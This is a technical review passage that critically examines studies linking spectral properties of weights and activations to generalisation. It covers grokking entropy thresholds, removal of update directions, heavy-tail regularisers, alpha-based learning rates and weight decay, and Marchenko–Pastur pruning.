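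The network is a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. In ten runs, the entropy started near 0.78 and fell while the network still failed on unseen pairs. When test accuracy reached 99%, after 14,360 steps on average, the entropy averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. The paper treats 0.609 as a threshold that a network crosses before it generalises, but some networks generalised while their entropy was still above it. In a repeat with five seeds, three networks did the same. The reported lead time of 1,020 steps is for the first rapid drop in entropy, not for crossing the threshold.

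To delay the fall, the paper mixes the activations of different examples at every training step. Each example keeps 90% of its own activations and receives 10% of another's. Other runs also rescale the weights so that their norm follows its usual course.

| Condition | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing with a matched weight norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

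The paper concludes that the fall in entropy, not the weight norm, drives generalisation. However, mixing probably does not act on the entropy directly. If z and z′ are the activations of two unrelated examples with covariance matrix Σ, the mixture has covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(0.9z+0.1z')=(0.81+0.01)\,\Sigma=0.82\,\Sigma.$$

Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the entropy stays the same. Mixing can therefore change the entropy only by changing what the network learns. It may make the task harder, since the last layer receives a blend of two examples with different answers. Slower learning would delay both the fall in entropy and generalisation.

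The paper also says that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold. If so, all ten networks generalised without crossing it.

Matching the norm rules out the explanation that mixing delays grokking by changing the size of the weights. But the mixing is the same in the last two rows, so the extra 3,244 steps must come from the rescaling or from chance. Runs with rescaling but no mixing would separate the two effects. The paper notes other possible side effects, including changes to the gradients and to the optimiser's running averages, and describes its evidence as "interventional" rather than fully causal.

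In a 2024 study, Branton DeMoss and others came closer to testing weight spectra. They added a penalty on the spectral entropy of the weight matrices to the training loss, which induced grokking. Because spectral entropy ignores scale, the penalty can't work just by shrinking the weights. This result fits the related evidence for effective rank.

### Predicting when a network will grok

The entropy study also fits a formula for the number of steps left before grokking, where H is the current entropy:

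$$\Delta T \approx 245{,}000\,(H-0.609)^{1.65}$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 more steps. The 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either way, so the forecast barely narrows down the time. The formula explains 54% of the variation in the remaining time, compared with only 7% for the weight norm in a similar comparison. The paper did not test the number of steps already completed, which is an obvious alternative predictor.

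The headline forecasting error of 4.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because it applies just before grokking. Entropy is measured every 200 steps, so anyone who predicted at the last measurement before grokking that it would happen immediately would be wrong by at most 200 steps, or about 1.4% of the average run. The paper also reports an average warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true time, but nobody could identify that forecast during training.

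The account fails for a fully connected network trained on arithmetic modulo 41. Its spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the values at which the transformers generalised, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The paper concludes that a fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient, and suggests that attention helps a network find the Fourier solution. Attention can't be essential, since the fully connected networks of Kataria and of Minegishi and colleagues grokked on modular arithmetic. The failed network clearly memorised despite its low entropy, so low entropy alone is not a reliable sign of generalisation.

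### Removing the leading update directions

Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, tested the directions in which weights move during training. Xu took five successive updates to the attention weights, found the two leading directions v₁ and v₂, and removed the part of the weights θ that lay along them:

$$\theta\;\to\;\theta-(v_1\cdot\theta)\,v_1-(v_2\cdot\theta)\,v_2$$

On the bracket task, removing the leading directions reduced accuracy by 58 percentage points on average over three seeds. Removing two random directions instead changed accuracy by less than 0.01 points in each of 20 trials. Xu therefore describes the leading directions as more than 4,000 times as important as random ones. On SCAN, removing the leading directions lowered a grokked network's accuracy by 49 points.

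Xu argues that the size of the removed weights can't explain the difference, because both removals take away two dimensions. But one pair of dimensions can contain much more of the weights' squared length than another. If each of the transformer's two layers has the usual four 128 × 128 attention matrices, θ has 131,072 entries. Two random directions then contain on average 2/131,072 of its squared length, or 0.0015%, so removing them would hardly affect any network.

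The leading directions probably contain far more of the weight vector θ. The weight-decay part of each update is −ηλθ, which is parallel to θ. Xu found that at grokking, weight decay supplied about 95% of the update energy along v₁ on the bracket task and 99.8% on SCAN. If the updates consisted only of weight decay, v₁ would be parallel to θ, and removing the v₁ component would set every attention weight to zero.

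This could also explain why moving the weights slightly along v₁ barely changed the outputs, which Xu considers a paradox. A small step along θ rescales all the attention weights a little, while removing θ deletes them. But this can't be the whole explanation on the bracket task, because late in training the gradient again supplied 87% of the update energy along v₁.

Removing a component can show that a network depends on it, but not that it is responsible for generalisation. Deleting a large part of a memorising network's weights would also make it fail on the training examples. Xu found that a memorising network on SCAN lost only 3 points, but that network had trained without weight decay, and a network that has not generalised has less test accuracy to lose. A better control would remove the same weight norm in random directions and compare the damage on training and test examples.

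In another, more informative experiment, Xu continued training a bracket network that had already grokked, using four levels of weight decay. Without decay, test accuracy was 97.3% and the weight norm was 40.4, compared with 98.2% and 15.3 at the original level. The network therefore didn't need continued decay to keep its solution. This supports the explanation in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* that the very large σ1/σ2 on this task is a later effect of weight decay. Measuring σ1/σ2 in the same four runs would test this explanation directly.

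### Penalties that promote heavy tails

If heavy tails help a network generalise, rewarding them during training should improve test accuracy. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for each layer to the training loss. One version penalises weighted alpha, α log λmax, and another penalises the stable rank. Two more are based on prior assumptions, one that the eigenvalues follow a power law and the other that the largest eigenvalue follows the Fréchet distribution, which describes extremes of heavy-tailed data.

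The baselines were no penalty, weight decay and a penalty on σ1². These are the test accuracies on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and CIFAR-10:

| Penalty | Fully connected, KMNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19% | 54.97% | 92.65% |
| Weight decay | 89.44% | 55.56% | 93.15% |
| σ1² | 89.27% | 55.27% | 92.78% |
| Weighted alpha | 89.60% | 55.72% | 93.04% |
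| Stable rank | 89.48% | 55.82% | 93.19% |
| Power-law prior | 89.58% | 55.44% | 92.85% |
| Fréchet prior | 89.64% | 55.45% | 93.07% |

Every heavy-tail penalty beats no penalty, but ordinary weight decay provides most of the gain. The best heavy-tail method beats weight decay by 0.20, 0.26 and 0.04 points. The last difference is smaller than the standard error, and picking the best of four heavy-tail methods biases the comparison in their favour.

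The results also don't show that heavier tails caused the improvement. Training can reduce weighted alpha by shrinking all the weights, which lowers λmax but leaves α unchanged. If λmax is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a larger α, which means a lighter tail, lowers the penalty.

The stable rank avoids this problem because rescaling the matrix doesn't change it. Penalising it makes σ1 larger relative to the other singular values, whereas penalising σ1² reduces σ1. Both penalties improved accuracy in all three settings, so part of the benefit may come from general regularisation.

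### Learning rates set from α

Other methods use α to decide how to train each layer. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, give layers with a high α a higher learning rate, on the theory that they have learned too little. At the start of each epoch, layer i receives the rate

$$\eta_i=\eta\left[s_1+(s_2-s_1)\frac{\alpha_i-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}\right],$$

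where η is the base rate and s₁ and s₂ are the limits, usually about 0.5 and 1.5. If three layers have exponents of 2, 3 and 4, their rates are 0.5η, η and 1.5η.

The main baseline was ordinary gradient descent with a tuned learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. Temperature balancing gave higher test accuracy than this baseline in every combination of image data set and network tested, averaged over five seeds. It also beat a penalty on the largest singular value in all but two cases, VGG19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. None of the other spectral measures tested in the same rule did as well as α.

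This supports using α to rank layers, but not the claims that good values lie between 2 and 6 and that 2 is ideal, because adding 3 to every α would leave all the learning rates unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also fit α to the largest half of the eigenvalues, regardless of where the power law seems to start. Accuracy was lower when they searched for the best-fitting start, as Martin and Mahoney do. α may therefore be useful because it reflects how widely the larger eigenvalues are spread, whether or not they follow a power law.

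### Weight decay and learning rates in language models

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to weight decay in language models, so matrices with a higher α get stronger decay. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) returns to learning rates, with multipliers from 1 to 5. The table gives perplexity on unseen text (the exponential of the average loss per token); lower is better. The decay columns use the best of three base strengths. The two studies used different training data, so their results are not comparable.

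| Parameters | Uniform decay | Decay set from α | Uniform learning rate | Learning rate set from α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.39 | 31.56 | 21.94 | 20.30 |
| 135 million | 22.99 | 22.55 | 17.86 | 17.03 |
| 350 million | 16.74 | 16.66 | 12.96 | 12.71 |
| 1 billion | 14.66 | 14.55 | 9.77 | 9.59 |

The gains are real but smaller in larger models. For the 135-million-parameter model at one base strength, six seeds averaged 23.12 with uniform decay and 22.54 with AlphaDecay, each with a standard deviation of 0.03.

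AlphaDecay gives matrices different amounts of weight decay, but it also raises the average, because its multipliers run from 0.67 to 3 or 5. Two rules that kept the average fixed gained almost nothing, but they also varied the decay much less between matrices. In a separate sweep, no uniform decay did as well as AlphaDecay. A higher average is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

A better test of the diagnosis is to keep the rule and replace α with another measure. He and colleagues did this for the 135-million-parameter model:

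| Base decay | Uniform | α | Gradient norm | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 22.99 | 22.76 | 22.86 | 23.27 |
| 0.000005 | 23.14 | 22.55 | 22.71 | 22.91 |
| 0.000001 | 24.14 | 23.49 | 23.80 | 23.60 |

α was best each time, but the gradient norm, which is not a spectral measure of the weights, recovered 52–72% of its gain. Much of the benefit seems to come from treating matrices unevenly in roughly the right way.

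The shape of the matrices could produce part of this pattern without any learning. In this model, the attention matrices are 768 × 768 and the feed-forward matrices are 768 × 2,048. Applying the same estimate of α to the Marchenko–Pastur bulk gives about 2.1 for an untrained square matrix and 3.0 for an untrained feed-forward one. The rule would therefore give more decay from the start to the feed-forward matrices, which also had higher exponents during training. AlphaDecay cites earlier evidence that tuning decay separately for attention and feed-forward matrices helps, without using α.

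Shape probably doesn't explain everything either. As described earlier, Hu and colleagues improved results by correcting α for shape, so α seems to contain some information about the layers beyond their shape. Shuffling the multipliers among matrices of the same shape would show how much.

The learning-rate study provides some evidence that giving layers different rates is not enough on its own to improve results. Three other methods that set a separate rate for each layer did no better than a tuned uniform rate at any model size. The one-billion-parameter model performed very badly when the rate was raised fivefold for all layers, with a perplexity of 30.56. But the study's own method also always gives the embedding and output layers the highest rate, regardless of their current α, and this improved the results. *Asymmetric Looped Transformers* (2026) has since adopted the method for a different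 architecture.

Neither study tests memorisation. The AlphaDecay models never saw the same text twice, so they had little opportunity to fit their training data without also improving on new text. Lower perplexity in this setting mostly means a model learned more from the same amount of data. AlphaDecay also raised α in the attention matrices while lowering it in the feed-forward ones, so its success supports balancing α between layers more than the idea that a smaller α is always better.

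### Pruning guided by the random bulk

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) fits the bulk expected of a random matrix to each layer's spectrum, and prunes more weights from layers that match it closely. The match can vary a lot within one network. In a trained vision transformer, the bulk contained 73% of the spectrum in one matrix and 99.73% in another.

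The simplest version removes or thins out the part of a matrix below the edge of the bulk. A second version, sparsify–estimate–restore, first removes too many weights, then uses the fit to set how many each layer keeps and restores the most useful ones. A hybrid uses magnitude pruning at low sparsity and the second version at higher sparsity. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, after brief retraining. The unpruned network scored 85.11%.

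| Weights removed | Smallest weights | Below the bulk edge | Sparsify–estimate–restore | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.16% | 85.14% | 84.98% | 85.17% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.27% | 83.37% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 77.94% | 78.01% |

At 50% sparsity, using the bulk edge directly gains 0.90 points over magnitude pruning, and the restoration version gains another 0.70. At 70%, restoration adds more than the bulk edge does. The diagnosis therefore seems useful, but the largest gains depend on choosing which weights to restore. Running the same restoration step with budgets based only on layer size, as in ERK, would show how much the spectral fit contributes to those gains.

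Berlyand and colleagues' guarantee requires the part removed by pruning to have little effect on the network's output for the training inputs. Pruning then preserves the network's answer to every training example whose margin is more than twice that effect. They do not claim that everything below the edge is noise, which agrees with the earlier example of a learned direction that was too weak to leave the bulk but could still dominate a layer's response. A network that had memorised random labels could also meet the guarantee's condition, so being able to prune the bulk safely is not a sign that the remaining weights generalise.
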